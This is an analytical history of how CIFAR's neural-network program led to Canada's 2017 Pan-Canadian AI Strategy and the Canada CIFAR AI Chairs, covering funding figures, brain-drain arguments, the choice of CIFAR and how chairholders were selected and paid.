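# The Origins of the Canada CIFAR AI Chairs Program in Canada's 2017 AI Strategy

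## CIFAR and the neural-network research it funded before 2017

In March 2017, Canada's federal budget set aside $125 million for a Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy, and the government asked CIFAR, a research non-profit in Toronto, to develop and run it. The largest part of the money went to the Canada CIFAR AI Chairs, five-year awards meant to bring AI researchers to Canada and keep those already there. CIFAR's reputation in AI came largely from a much smaller program on neural networks, which it had funded since 2004, when most computer scientists thought the subject was a dead end.

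### How CIFAR's programs work

CIFAR opened in July 1982 as the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research. According to CIFAR's timeline *40 years*, the idea came from John Leyerle, dean of graduate studies at the University of Toronto, who wanted a Canadian hub for basic research in every field from the humanities to the life sciences. CIFAR chooses a broad question, appoints researchers from several disciplines and countries as fellows, and pays for them to meet. It has no laboratories, so the fellows stay at their own universities. They also receive modest funds for their research and collaborations; in recent years, "catalyst" grants for joint projects have been at most $50,000. Research Money's *CIFAR adds four new programs to portfolio of international research teams* reported that each program runs for five years and that CIFAR renews most of them at least once.

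Canada's three federal granting councils (one for natural sciences and engineering, one for health, and one for the social sciences and humanities) pay for most university research. An evaluation by Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the federal department that funds CIFAR, found that council money largely pays for the research itself, including salaries and equipment, while CIFAR's money mainly brings researchers together (ISED, 2022). The councils had a combined budget of $3.6 billion in 2020–21, about a hundred times CIFAR's. Most fellows in Canada depend on both. In an ISED survey of members of CIFAR's research programs, 51 of the 58 respondents from Canadian institutions also held council grants.

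### Neural networks and deep learning

A neural network is a computer program built from many simple units, loosely modelled on nerve cells and arranged in layers. Each unit takes numbers from the previous layer, multiplies each by a weight (a number that sets how strongly one unit affects another), adds up the results and passes on an output. Programmers give the network many examples of inputs with their correct outputs, rather than writing rules for the task, and a training procedure adjusts the weights until the network's outputs come close to the correct ones.

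Geoffrey Hinton, the University of Toronto computer scientist who led CIFAR's neural-network program, explained in a slide talk to the university's governing council, *Artificial Intelligence and the Vector Institute*, why the training procedure matters so much. The obvious method, he wrote, is to change one weight slightly, measure whether the network does better, and keep the change if it does. That is far too slow for a network with millions of weights. Back-propagation compares the output with the correct answer and sends the error backwards through the layers, which gives the effect of changing every weight at once.

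Deep learning is machine learning that uses networks with several layers. CIFAR's *Learning in Machines & Brains* describes a network for images in which the first layer takes in the value of each pixel and each later layer adds a level of abstraction.

Neural networks went in and out of fashion. In Hinton's telling, networks with a single layer of features lost out in the 1960s to symbolic AI, in which a program manipulates symbols by explicit rules. Back-propagation revived interest in neural networks in the 1980s, but researchers turned away again in the 1990s because other machine-learning methods did better on the modest datasets then available. CIFAR returned to the subject soon afterward.

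### From the first AI program to Learning in Machines & Brains

CIFAR's first research program, Artificial Intelligence, Robotics & Society, began in 1983. Its members worked mostly on computer vision and on knowledge representation, which means putting facts into a form that a computer can reason with. In July 1983, CIFAR appointed its first senior fellow, the neurologist William Tatton. Hinton (2024), in *Curriculum Vitae*, dates his own CIFAR fellowship from 1987. He was at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh from October 1982 to June 1987, so CIFAR's timeline is wrong to place him in the first cohort.

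He moved to Toronto that year, "partly because CIFAR offered me a fellowship," he told Do (2025) in *Reach 2025*. The fellowship let him pursue his research alongside his teaching. The natural sciences council, NSERC, gave him an operating grant the same year, worth $36,000 a year for three years. Graeme Hirst, a colleague in the Toronto department, recalls in Toronto Global's *The Toronto Region AI Origin Story* that most people in AI thought neural networks "were going nowhere."

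CIFAR closed the program in 1995 and then had no AI program for about nine years, a gap that accounts of its long commitment to the field tend to omit. Hinton remained a fellow until 1998, when he left for University College London to found the Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit, with £10 million from the Gatsby Foundation for the ten years to 2008. He returned to Toronto in October 2001.

Hinton ran a CIFAR workshop on the future of machine learning in Toronto in July 2002 and another on neural computation in Vancouver in December 2003. That year CIFAR also gave him $10,000 to write a proposal. He submitted it in 2004 with collaborators including Yoshua Bengio, of the Université de Montréal, and David Fleet, a computer-vision researcher, and CIFAR accepted it under the name Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception (NCAP). The program aimed to learn how the brain interprets what it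 sees and to build machines that learn in similar ways (quoted in Sandusky, 2024, *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics*). Richard Zemel, Brendan Frey and Nando de Freitas joined in Canada, and members from abroad included Yann LeCun of New York University, Andrew Ng, Sebastian Seung and Max Welling.

NCAP held two or three workshops in most years, on subjects ranging from the perception of human motion to energy-based learning algorithms. It also ran a week-long summer school, first held in Toronto in 2005 with 28 students. Hinton's CV lists one every summer up to 2011. The programme of the third, CIFAR's *Neural Computation & Adaptive Perception Summer School* (2007), shows the typical mix of subjects. Hinton and Bengio taught deep networks, and the other three tutors lectured on human and animal vision. Ilya Sutskever, who later co-founded OpenAI,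 was among the students who presented their own work.

CIFAR says it renewed the program in 2008, 2014, 2019 and 2025. Hinton's CV puts the first renewal grant in 2009, probably because CIFAR made the decision in 2008 and the money started the next year. Hinton remained director until 2013, the year Google bought his start-up, according to CIFAR's *Geoffrey Hinton*. Bengio and LeCun then ran the program together, and it took its present name, Learning in Machines & Brains. About a decade after the launch, it had 38 members, according to Brain Canada's *Creating computers that work like the human brain*. Konrad Kording and Timothy Lillicrap direct it now.

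### What the program cost

Press accounts put CIFAR's commitment to NCAP at about $10 million over ten years. Hinton's list of grants shows half that, with $2.5 million over five years from 2004 and another $2.5 million over five years from 2009, or $500,000 a year for the whole network.

Overheads may explain part of the difference. ISED's spending table lists $796,000 for Learning in Machines & Brains in 2016, rising to $1.25 million in 2019 and then falling during the pandemic. It separately lists $3.25 million in 2016 for support to all the programs. With a share of that support proportional to its size, Learning in Machines & Brains cost about $1.04 million in 2016, so a journalist who counted overheads could reasonably arrive at a million a year. This is a guess about how the figure arose, and it applies 2016 overheads to an earlier decade, so the grants that Hinton lists are more reliable.

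The figure of $10 million a year that some web pages give for CIFAR's neural-network funding cannot be right, because CIFAR's fourteen research programs together spent $10.5 million in 2016, before support costs. CIFAR's total revenue that year was $19 million.

### How much credit CIFAR deserves

People often credit CIFAR's support for Canada's lead in deep learning. They argue that the neural-network research group CIFAR funded would not have existed without it, that the group's members made the advances that mattered, and that those advances made Canada strong in AI.

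Hinton, Bengio and LeCun are likely to name CIFAR when asked what kept neural-network research alive, Kate Allen wrote in the Toronto Star. ArnoldIT's *Neural Networks Finally Have Their Day* reproduces the passage. The three are well placed to know, but they also received CIFAR money. ISED's survey is a little more systematic. Of 160 respondents, 38 (24%) said their research would not have happened without CIFAR, and 100 of 163 (about 61%, although ISED prints 63%) said it might have happened but would have suffered in scope, quality or timing. The respondents came from all of CIFAR's programs between 2016 and 2021, so their answers are only weak evidence about a group that formed in 2004. ISED also cautions that the effect of federal money is hard to isolate because there are other funders.

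Hinton's own movements are a better test of CIFAR's influence, because later events depended on his being in Toronto. CIFAR was part of the reason he came in 1987. But when he returned from London in 2001, he held no CIFAR fellowship and NCAP did not yet exist. The following year he received a Canada Research Chair, a federally funded professorship. CIFAR can hardly take the main credit for his return, and without it there would have been no NCAP in Toronto.

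CIFAR has a stronger claim to credit for the network around Hinton. He was in Toronto, Bengio in Montreal and LeCun in New York, and they wanted to talk to neuroscientists as well as to each other. CIFAR's model was designed to fund regular meetings of such a group. Council grants tend to stay within one discipline and pay for one laboratory's work, so it is not obvious who else in Canada would have paid for the meetings.

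The usual example of these advances is a 2006 paper by Hinton, Osindero and Teh, *A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets*. At the time, back-propagation worked on shallow networks but was slow or unsuccessful on networks with many layers. Hinton, Osindero and Teh trained the network one layer at a time. Each layer learned to find structure in the output of the layer below, without being given correct answers, and the resulting weights became the starting point for a slower round of training on the whole network. This starting point made the later training far more efficient, according to *An Introductory Review of Deep Learning for Prediction Models With Big Data*. The 2006 paper did much to persuade people that deep networks could be trained.

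"A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets" appeared when NCAP was two years old, and LeCun, a fellow member, handled the paper for the journal. But much of the work drew on research and collaborations that predated the program. Simon Osindero and Yee-Whye Teh had both finished doctorates under Hinton by 2004, and Teh was in Singapore by the time the paper appeared. The method for training a single layer was based on contrastive divergence, a technique Hinton had published in 2002. CIFAR was also not the only funder. The table shows the main grants for machine-learning research in Hinton's CV from his return to Toronto until the end of his time as director.

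| Year of award | Funder | Amount | For |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | NSERC | $121,000 a year | Hinton's research |
| 2002 | Canada Research Chairs | $1.4 million over seven years | Hinton's chair in machine learning |
| 2002 | Canada Foundation for Innovation and Ontario Innovation Trust | $487,714 | Computers and software |
| 2004 | CIFAR | $2.5 million over five years | NCAP, all members |
| 2007 | NSERC | $610,000 over five years | Hinton's research |
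| 2009 | CIFAR | $2.5 million over five years | NCAP, all members |
| 2012 | NSERC | $610,000 over five years | Hinton's research |
| 2013 | Google | $1 million over two years | Hinton and four colleagues, including Bengio and LeCun |

In 2004, NSERC and the research chair together supported one professor with $321,000 a year, while CIFAR supported an international network with $500,000. A witness before the Senate of Canada attributed the country's standing in deep learning to years of federal funding for basic research, provided through CIFAR and other bodies.

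Much of the science also came from elsewhere. Hinton published the best-known paper on back-propagation in 1986, with David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams, while he was at Carnegie Mellon and held American grants. LeCun was working in the United States when he developed convolutional networks, the design that Hinton's group used for its 2012 success in image recognition. In his slides, Hinton credits NSERC and CIFAR under the heading of how Canadian research "precipitated the AI revolution", but earlier in the same talk he attributes the success of deep networks after 2009 to large amounts of data, large amounts of computing power and "a few technical tricks." The 2012 system learned from ImageNet, a huge set of labelled photographs that researchers at American universities had assembled, and it ran on graphics chips made for video games. The data and the chips would have arrived without CIFAR,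 but it made a small contribution. It held a workshop on graphics chips for machine learning in May 2011, and the CIFAR-10 set of 60,000 small colour images, which dates from 2009, became a standard test for the field.

The last step, from advances to national strength, holds for Toronto and Montreal. Hinton's slides list breakthroughs in speech recognition (2009) and image classification (2012) at Toronto and in machine translation (2014) at Montreal, and both cities had been in NCAP from the start. Edmonton, the third centre in the 2017 strategy, was known for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. None of the early Canadian members whom Sandusky names worked in Edmonton. Even in Toronto and Montreal, strong research did not guarantee that researchers stayed. The Taipei Times (2017) reported that many young Canadian AI scientists had left for American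 companies.

CIFAR helped draw Hinton to Toronto in 1987, and from 2004 its NCAP program paid for a scattered group of researchers to keep meeting and to teach students while their subject was unpopular. That probably made some of the advances in deep learning happen sooner, and it made them more likely to happen in Toronto and Montreal. But Canada would probably have had strong deep-learning groups without CIFAR, given what NSERC and the Canada Research Chairs were already spending. NCAP's success is rather weak evidence for the policy that followed it. NCAP spent about half a million dollars a year on meetings for people who already had posts and laboratories, whereas the AI chairs would pay individual researchers to come to Canada or to stay.

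## Why the 2017 budget paid to keep AI researchers, and why CIFAR got the job

Finance minister Bill Morneau presented the budget on 22 March 2017. Its first chapter, the Government of Canada's *Skills, Innovation and Middle Class Jobs* (2017), covers the AI strategy in a few paragraphs. The government proposed to spend $125 million "to retain and attract top academic talent" and to increase the number of graduate students and researchers in AI and deep learning. It wanted Montreal, Toronto-Waterloo and Edmonton, which it named as the main centres of expertise, to work together, and hoped companies would then choose Canada for their AI investments. CIFAR would be "responsible for administering the funding."

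The budget's paragraphs on AI do not mention chairs. The chairs first appear eight days later in Department of Finance Canada's *Growing Canada's Advantage in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a news release for the launch of the Vector Institute in Toronto. Because the gap was so short, officials had probably agreed on the chairs before the budget came out.

The government booked the whole $125 million to the fiscal year 2016–17, which had nine days left, although it planned to spread the spending over five years. This kept the strategy out of the projected costs for 2017–18 and later. No other measure in the chapter has any cost in 2016–17. The money reached CIFAR slowly. ISED's table of CIFAR's revenue shows $87,000 from the strategy in 2017, $5.7 million in 2018 and a total of $66.1 million by 2021, a little over half of the $125 million.

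In the same chapter, the budget gave CIFAR another $35 million over five years for its ordinary work on international research networks. The AI strategy, at an average of $25 million a year, would more than double CIFAR's revenue.

In a brief explanation, the government said that public support and university expertise had made Canada a leader in AI, that other countries wanted its people and ideas, and that Canada would benefit only if the work stayed there. This justified spending $125 million only if Canada was unusually strong in AI, was losing researchers, would gain something by keeping them, and could keep them with public research money.

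### Canada's strength in AI

The evidence for Canada's strength in AI is good, though most counts of AI researchers came after the budget. Element AI, a Montreal company that Bengio co-founded, published an early count in 2018. It found 22,064 people worldwide with PhDs who could work in AI research and applications. Canada had 1,154 of them, behind only the United States (9,010) and the United Kingdom (1,861), according to BetaKit's *Element AI global talent report finds Canada has third-largest concentration*.

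Canada's rank depends on the counting method. That count put China behind Canada, which is hard to believe. A year later, Element AI counted authors at AI conferences and found that 11% worked for employers in China and 4% for employers in Canada, the same share as for Germany and Japan. But 4% is still a lot for a country with about half a percent of the world's people.

The columnist David Crane, in Research Money's *Canada lacks the institutional structure to invest in the future*, accepted that Canada was "an important player" but complained that the government boasted as if it were the only one. This is a fair criticism of the government's language, but it doesn't weaken the case for building on an existing strength, which Crane himself thought made sense.

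### How many researchers were leaving

The usual example of Canada losing AI researchers is Google's purchase in March 2013 of DNNresearch, which Hinton and two graduate students had founded a year earlier. Foteini Agrafioti, who runs the Royal Bank of Canada's AI research arm, said that American companies then started hiring students and professors from Canada, and "the exodus" began (Hemmadi, 2022, *Canada bet big on a national AI strategy. Is it paying off?*).

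Students are a better example of an exodus than Hinton, who kept a base in Toronto. Smith (2017) reported in *How Canada has emerged as a leader in artificial intelligence* that by late 2017 Hinton was working part-time at Google's office there and advising the Vector Institute. Cameron Schuler, who ran Amii in Edmonton, told Smith that the institute had spent 15 years training students without having "places for them to go in Canada." Doina Precup, a McGill computer scientist, said that three years earlier she would not have advised her PhD graduates to look for research jobs in the country.

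In *CIFAR unveils first cohort of AI chairs* (Mann, 2018), Elissa Strome, who runs the strategy at CIFAR, recalled the fear of "losing that critical mass of research expertise." Henderson (2017) wrote in *Vector Institute aims to play key role* that many highly accomplished researchers had left, which had pushed government, universities and industry to act together.

These people knew the field well, but most of those quoted worked for organizations that stood to gain from the strategy. None of them gave a number, and the government didn't give one in its budget either. The best-known figures came two years later, when BetaKit's *Element AI report shows artificial intelligence talent leaving Canada* gave an outflow of 45% and an inflow of 33% for Canada, compared with 18% and 21% for the United States.

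Element AI (2019) sampled people who had published at 21 AI conferences in 2018 and looked at where they had gone to work after their doctorates. Some had presumably graduated many years before, so the 45% figure is not the share of any one year's new PhDs who left Canada, and it cannot show whether departures were rising before the budget. A foreign student who took a doctorate in Montreal and then went home would count as a departure. The figure would miss a professor who trained in the United States, taught in Toronto and then left for a job in California, although the strategy was largely about keeping such people.

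ISED also cites an index of net migration among LinkedIn members with AI skills, on which Canada rose 20 places between 2015 and 2019 to reach fourth. It must have been around 24th in 2015, which is a poor position for a supposed leader. But a ranking does not show whether Canada was losing more people than it gained, and most LinkedIn members with AI skills are not professors. Canada was almost certainly losing some of its AI researchers, though it is much less clear how many, and the government seems to have acted mainly on what people in the field told it.

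### Who benefits when researchers stay

Louis Têtu, chief executive of Coveo, a Quebec City company that sells AI search software, thinks foreign companies get too much of the benefit of Canadian AI research. He told Hemmadi that Canada had "serious questions to ask itself" if Facebook was paying McGill's head of AI. He was referring to Joelle Pineau, a McGill professor Facebook chose in September 2017 to lead its new Montreal laboratory. Têtu said he respected her, but compared the arrangement to giving a foreign drug company first option on the best molecules from a publicly funded medical institute.

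Other researchers had arrangements like Pineau's. Precup divided her time between McGill and DeepMind, owned by Google's parent company, and admitted that she spent less time at the university as a result, though she still taught and supervised students. By 2022, the scientists most closely associated with the three institutes all worked with American technology companies or their subsidiaries: Hinton with Google, Bengio with ServiceNow, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning at the University of Alberta, mostly with DeepMind.

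Hemmadi also collected the replies:

- Garth Gibson, then Vector's chief executive, pointed out that 35 of the institute's 46 industry sponsors were Canadian. In his view the real problem was that Canadian companies "didn't know what to do with" what their researchers had found, while the largest foreign companies did.
- Sutton said that DeepMind's 25 researchers in Edmonton were part of the tax base and that Canada had "an amazing deal." He and some of his colleagues had also moved to Alberta from the United States, against the usual direction of the brain drain.
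- Strome said that the researchers still published their work, whoever employed them, so it was "equally available for everybody" to profit from.
- Cam Linke, Amii's chief executive, said that Hinton, Sutton and Bengio were all still training students, most of whom would join or start other companies nearby.

Strome's reply does not help much, because if everybody can use the results, Canada gains no more from a paper written in Toronto than from one written in California. Gibson's figure shows who sponsors Vector, not who earns money from its research, and he concedes much of Têtu's complaint in his explanation. Linke's reply is the strongest, because a student needs a supervisor in the same city, while a published paper can be read anywhere. But it only works if there are good jobs nearby when the students finish, and people had worried about an exodus because those jobs were lacking.

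The budget chapter contains a version of Têtu's objection. The Government of Canada wrote that Canadian businesses tend to underinvest in research and development, so Canadian discoveries are often more successful in other countries. Keeping professors in Canada does not change how much Canadian companies invest. CIFAR's president, Alan Bernstein (2018), made the same complaint about Canada in general but called AI an exception, pointing to companies such as Element AI. That example is weaker now, because ServiceNow bought Element AI in 2020.

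More recent figures also support Têtu's view. The C.D. Howe Institute (2025), a Toronto policy think tank, ranks Canada second in the world for top-tier AI researchers, but only 20th in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, for AI adoption in 2023. This suggests that a country can do excellent AI research for years without its businesses making much use of it. It does not prove Têtu right, because adopting AI is not the same as profiting from inventions.

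David McFarlane, who was policy director to innovation minister Navdeep Bains, defended the choice to fund research first. He told Hemmadi that AI was "largely academic" at the time and that other federal programs later financed companies that used it. In its April 2021 budget, the government set aside $185 million to help commercialize AI, so it seems to have partly accepted the criticism.

### Competing with company salaries

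Universities could not match what companies paid. Tomi Poutanen, a co-founder of the Vector Institute, said in a 2017 conference talk that many students got seven-figure offers as soon as they finished their degrees, ITBusiness.ca reported. CIFAR first planned to award 50 five-year chairs. The $86.5 million for chairs would have provided about $346,000 a year for each, which also had to pay for students.

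The case for the strategy therefore depends on researchers wanting other things too. In an article published by RBC, Hinton listed access to large amounts of data, time to pursue ideas that might fail, and colleagues with similar goals. Public money can pay for time and colleagues. Data is harder to provide because companies own much of it.

Joint appointments are probably the more important answer. People whom ISED interviewed for its evaluation said that the chance to hold a joint position with industry helped attract and keep researchers. The government does not need to match a Google salary if the researcher can stay at a Canadian university and be paid by Google as well. Têtu objects to this arrangement. A ban on outside work for foreign companies would have met his objection, but it would also have made researchers much harder to keep.

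An early dispute shows how hard it is to tell what made someone stay. In May 2017, Uber hired Raquel Urtasun, a University of Toronto expert on self-driving cars, to lead a research group in the city. Critics called it poaching. In *Uber's new Toronto research hub is a big win for Canada*, the university's president replied that she "would most likely have left Canada for good" without the Vector Institute and the federal strategy (Gertler, 2017). He may be right, though his university was one of Vector's main backers. The budget was only seven weeks old and CIFAR had not yet appointed any chairs, so at most the promise of the strategy helped to keep her. Uber's willingness to open an office in Toronto surely mattered too.

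Company laboratories also helped keep students in Canada. Precup told Smith that her students no longer had to leave Montreal because "all the big players are here." These laboratories may not have made public money unnecessary, because companies tend to open them where the leading professors already are. DeepMind chose Edmonton, where Sutton worked, for its first laboratory outside Britain. A grant that keeps one well-known professor may therefore also bring jobs for many people who never receive a grant. This seems to be the best argument for spending the money on professors.

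Growing student demand was another reason to pay for professors, even if none were leaving. Richard Zemel, Vector's research director, had 25 students in his undergraduate machine-learning class when he came to Toronto, and about 15 years later he had 520. Precup said hiring enough professors was one of the bottlenecks for universities.

### Lobbying and the three hubs

According to Mann, work on the strategy began in Montreal in late 2016, when industry and academic leaders met to discuss how to stop American companies from hiring away Canadian researchers. University administrators, along with executives from start-ups and large corporations, then lobbied the government for AI funding. They had little trouble persuading it, and McFarlane recalled that "out of all of the innovation work, it was an easy one to back."

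Governments were already funding the field. In September 2016 a federal research fund gave $93.6 million to three Montreal institutions, the Université de Montréal, Polytechnique Montréal and HEC Montréal, for deep learning. Quebec committed $100 million to AI in Montreal, and Ontario committed $50 million to Vector. By the time of the federal strategy, provinces were competing with each other as much as countries were.

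McFarlane said there were "active regional lobbies" and that the main difficulty was accommodating Canadian regionalism while treating the strategy as one national project. The government settled on three hubs, each with a well-known scientist in its top scientific role: Sutton at Amii in Edmonton, Hinton at Vector in Toronto and Bengio at Mila in Montreal.

The choice also made scientific sense, because Toronto and Montreal were strong in deep learning and Edmonton in reinforcement learning. Regional politics therefore cannot be the whole explanation. McFarlane was also only one insider, speaking almost five years later, and did not say which regions lobbied or what they asked for. The budget names the three areas, so the government had chosen the locations by 22 March. It lists Waterloo with Toronto, but Waterloo did not get its own institute.

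*The 2017 Federal Budget* (2017), by the Toronto consultancy Higher Education Strategy Associates, noted that the AI funding could be one of the budget's larger sums for universities and colleges, but that only the few with established AI centres would be able to get it.

### Why the government chose CIFAR

ISED funds the strategy through a contribution agreement with CIFAR, a contract under which a federal department pays an outside body to carry out a program. CIFAR has a separate agreement for its ordinary work. CIFAR reports its results to ISED against set targets, and ISED must evaluate the funding every five years.

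Kooperation International, a German website on research policy, lists four goals for the strategy. CIFAR was to help Canada produce and attract more AI researchers, build up three strong research centres, take a lead in thinking about what AI means for the economy, ethics, policy and law, and support AI researchers across the country. The government had mentioned attracting companies in the budget, but this was no longer a separate goal.

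According to ISED's figures, CIFAR passed 93% of the money to the three institutes and kept 7% for administration, coordination and its program on AI and society. On the full $125 million, CIFAR's share would be $8.75 million.

The government and CIFAR gave short, similar reasons for the choice. The government called CIFAR a leader in AI and devoted a paragraph of the budget to Learning in Machines & Brains. Strome told Voinigescu (2018), in *The Leading Edge*, that CIFAR's record of supporting AI research and bringing researchers together made it "the obvious choice." Bernstein wrote that the government "naturally turned to CIFAR" because CIFAR had long experience convening researchers and organizations. Strome and Bernstein both worked for CIFAR. None of these accounts mentions a competition or a comparison with the granting councils.

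The councils were a serious alternative to CIFAR. The chairs would pay for research and salaries, which the councils normally funded and CIFAR did not. The councils also had long experience running chair programs. In the same budget, the government created about 25 Canada 150 Research Chairs to attract scholars from abroad, with $117.6 million from an existing program that the councils run. One went to Alán Aspuru-Guzik, who left Harvard for the University of Toronto and Vector, so the councils could evidently recruit AI researchers too.

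There are some plausible reasons for passing them over, but they are inferences:

- The government wanted to fund three particular centres. Councils normally hold competitions that researchers across the country can enter, and the result might have been different.
- CIFAR already knew the people. Bengio co-directed its neural-network program, and Zemel and Sutton had links to it as well. This would have made it easier to get three rival cities to cooperate, although it also meant that CIFAR would be overseeing money for its own fellows.
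- The government was waiting for an independent review of its support for fundamental science, and may not have wanted to give the councils a large new program first. Higher Education Strategy Associates noticed that the 2017 budget did not mention the councils at all, probably for the first time in more than two decades. A senior official reportedly explained that the government was "happy with councils."

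CIFAR was a reasonable choice to coordinate the institutes. The case for having it run the chairs is weaker, because its success in AI had come from paying for meetings and workshops. Bernstein's own article quotes Philippe Beaudoin, a co-founder of Element AI, as saying that CIFAR was right to connect good researchers, and that at some point an extra million dollars matters less than giving them time to work together. This supports CIFAR's older programs but does little to explain why it should manage five-year awards to individuals.

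It is also unclear how much of the strategy CIFAR designed. The budget assigned CIFAR to administer the money. ISED later wrote that the government had selected CIFAR to "develop and lead" the strategy, while a speaker in parliamentary proceedings published on openparliament.ca said only that CIFAR "helped develop" it. Most likely the outline came from the talks of 2016 and early 2017, and CIFAR worked out the details after the budget.

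### The claim to be the first national AI strategy

Many details were still undecided. Higher Education Strategy Associates wrote in 2017 that the mandate "retains some ambiguity," since the government wanted both to train more people and to attract companies. The consultancy had to infer from the choice of CIFAR and the three locations that university research centres would get most of the money. Crane was harsher. "Simply announcing research grants is not a strategy," he wrote, complaining that the government had not set out its goals, Canada's strengths and weaknesses, or the consequences for skills and jobs.

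The United States has an earlier claim than Canada to the first national AI strategy. In October 2016, five months before the Canadian budget, the U.S. National Science and Technology Council published *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan*. Crane describes the plan as setting priorities for federal funding of AI research and providing a framework for identifying scientific and technological needs. The White House also published reports on AI's applications and policy questions, and on its effects on jobs. ISED nevertheless states that Canada was the first country to announce a national AI strategy, and CIFAR's *AICan 2020* (2020) calls Canada's strategy "the world's first national AI strategy."

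The American and Canadian plans differed little in scope, even if the American one covered only research and development, because the Canadian government described its own as a strategy "for research and talent." They differed more clearly in funding. The American plan set priorities for federal spending, whereas the Canadian government gave a fixed sum to a named organization. Canada can therefore claim to have had a funded national program before the United States did, but the Americans published a national plan first. Calling Canada's program the first of its kind in the world would also require ruling out earlier programs in other countries.

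## How the AI chairs were designed and launched

A Canada CIFAR AI Chair is a renewable five-year award to a researcher in Canada who belongs to one of the three institutes. The holder also has a university post, sometimes only as an adjunct professor. The award pays for students and adds to the holder's salary. Davidson (2026) reports in *Government of Canada and CIFAR announce $24M investment in top AI Talent* that 143 researchers held a chair by May 2026.

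### How CIFAR chose the researchers

Only Amii, Mila and the Vector Institute could nominate researchers for a chair, and researchers could not apply themselves, according to CIFAR's September 2018 web page *Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy*. If a university wanted a chair for one of its professors, its vice-president of research had to contact Strome, who would direct the university to the right institute. Candidates had to be leaders in their field or, if early in their careers, show that they could become leaders. Their research also had to fit the priorities of the nominating institute.

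An International Scientific Advisory Committee then reviewed the nominations. When it announced the committee in February, CIFAR said the members would evaluate each nomination and make recommendations to its board of directors, which would make the final decision (CIFAR, 2018). CIFAR paid the institutes under funding agreements that set out what chairs could spend the money on.

Nicolas Papernot, who studies the security and privacy of machine learning, was among the first researchers to go through this process. He was working at Google Brain, one of Google's AI laboratories, when CIFAR announced his chair in December 2018. He was not due to join the University of Toronto and Vector until fall 2019, according to the university's *Eight U of T researchers named AI chairs*. An institute could therefore promise a chair to someone who had not yet moved, which presumably made its job offer more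 attractive.

Shirley Tilghman, a former president of Princeton University, chaired the committee. CIFAR said it had seven members but listed eight people, perhaps because it did not count Tilghman. The others were:

- Jennifer Chayes, who ran three Microsoft research laboratories, including the one in Montreal
- Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at DeepMind
- Yann LeCun, chief AI scientist at Facebook and a professor at New York University
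- Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor and chief scientist for AI at Google Cloud
- Antoine Petit, president of France's national research agency, the CNRS
- Sebastian Seung, a Princeton neuroscientist
- Max Welling, a machine-learning professor at the University of Amsterdam

By September, CIFAR was also listing Seung as working at Samsung and Welling at Qualcomm, so six of the eight worked for technology companies. The government had created the chairs partly because such companies were hiring researchers away from Canada. By then, though, many of the people best able to judge AI research worked for companies.

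Personal ties are a more serious concern. The McGill Reporter's *Six McGill researchers named Canada CIFAR AI (CCAI) Chairs* lists the 14 researchers from Mila in the first group. Nine of them, including Bengio, belonged to Learning in Machines & Brains, the CIFAR program that Bengio and LeCun directed together. Five of the 14 worked for Google, DeepMind or Facebook, which also employed members of the committee. CIFAR did not say in its announcements whether committee members recused themselves when a colleague was considered.

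The committee may still have chosen well. Any qualified committee would have considered Bengio, and deep learning was still a small enough field that most qualified judges would have known the candidates. But the institutes that chose the nominees also received the money, so the committee was the main outside check on their choices. CIFAR called the review "rigorous" without saying how many nominations failed, so it is hard to tell how strong that check was.

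### Recruited and retained chairs

CIFAR sorted chairs into two categories, recruited and retained. In February 2018, CIFAR announced that it would appoint about 50 chairs and that at least half would "be recruited from outside Canada."

CIFAR later reported a broader category. Davidson (2019), in *Canada's top international AI talent grows to 80*, described recruited chairs as people who were taking up their first faculty position in Canada, or whom the institutes had recruited from the United States and elsewhere, or both. By this definition, a student who finished a doctorate in Montreal and became a professor there would count as recruited, as would a scientist at a company laboratory in Toronto who took a first university post.

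Some of these people might well have left Canada if they had not been given a chair, so it is reasonable to count them as a success for the program. But the number of recruited chairs cannot show whether CIFAR met its original aim, because it includes both people who came from abroad and people who were already in Canada.

The retained category had a similar problem. It covered researchers who already had a post in Canada, but CIFAR's published criteria did not require a competing job offer or any other sign that they might leave.

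### What the money paid for

CIFAR set aside $86.5 million for the chairs program, or 69% of the strategy's $125 million. After CIFAR's own share, about $30 million was left for the three institutes' other work.

CIFAR (2018) announced $30 million in December for the first 29 chairs, an average of about $1.03 million each. The announcement does not give the length of the awards, but both ISED and Davidson's later article give it as five years, which makes the average about $207,000 a year. The following spring, CIFAR said each chair would receive up to $1 million. Twenty-nine awards of that size would total $29 million, so most of the first group probably received close to the maximum.

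The funding agreements allowed four kinds of spending: graduate students, a salary supplement for the chairholder, administration, and minor hardware and equipment. ISED examined one institute's spending from January 2019 to March 2021 and found that 42% went to salaries and training for graduate students, 40% to the supplement, and 18% to everything else.

If those shares applied to an average chair in the first group, the $207,000 a year would break down as follows:

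| Use | Share | Per year | Over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate students | 42% | $87,000 | $434,000 |
| Salary supplement | 40% | $83,000 | $414,000 |
| Administration, equipment and other costs | 18% | $37,000 | $186,000 |

This is only an illustration. ISED did not name the institute, and the other two may have spent the money differently.

Much of the money supports graduate students, as ISED concluded, but almost as much went to the professors themselves. A supplement of $83,000 is a large raise for most professors, though probably not enough to match what a large technology company would pay. It could help persuade someone who already preferred university work or planned to combine it with a company job.

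The funding for students may have mattered just as much. People ISED interviewed said it let professors take on graduate students without worrying about how to pay them. A professor with a secure budget for students can plan several years ahead, which is harder with a series of short grants.

### Research freedom and the AI & Society program

CIFAR let chairs choose what to study, promising them "the freedom to carry out research, train students, and interact with industry." Mann reported that Roger Grosse, a University of Toronto professor in the first group of chairs, told the launch meeting he valued the "freedom of thought to go in new directions."

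The limits came earlier, at nomination, when a researcher whose work did not fit an institute's priorities, mostly in machine learning, was unlikely to get a chair. CIFAR named its priorities more openly in the program's second phase. Sandusky (2022), in *CIFAR, Amii and the Vector Institute name eight new Canada CIFAR AI Chairs*, listed them as health, energy and the environment, the fundamental science of AI, and its responsible use. Gillian Hadfield, who studies AI regulation, received a chair in that round.

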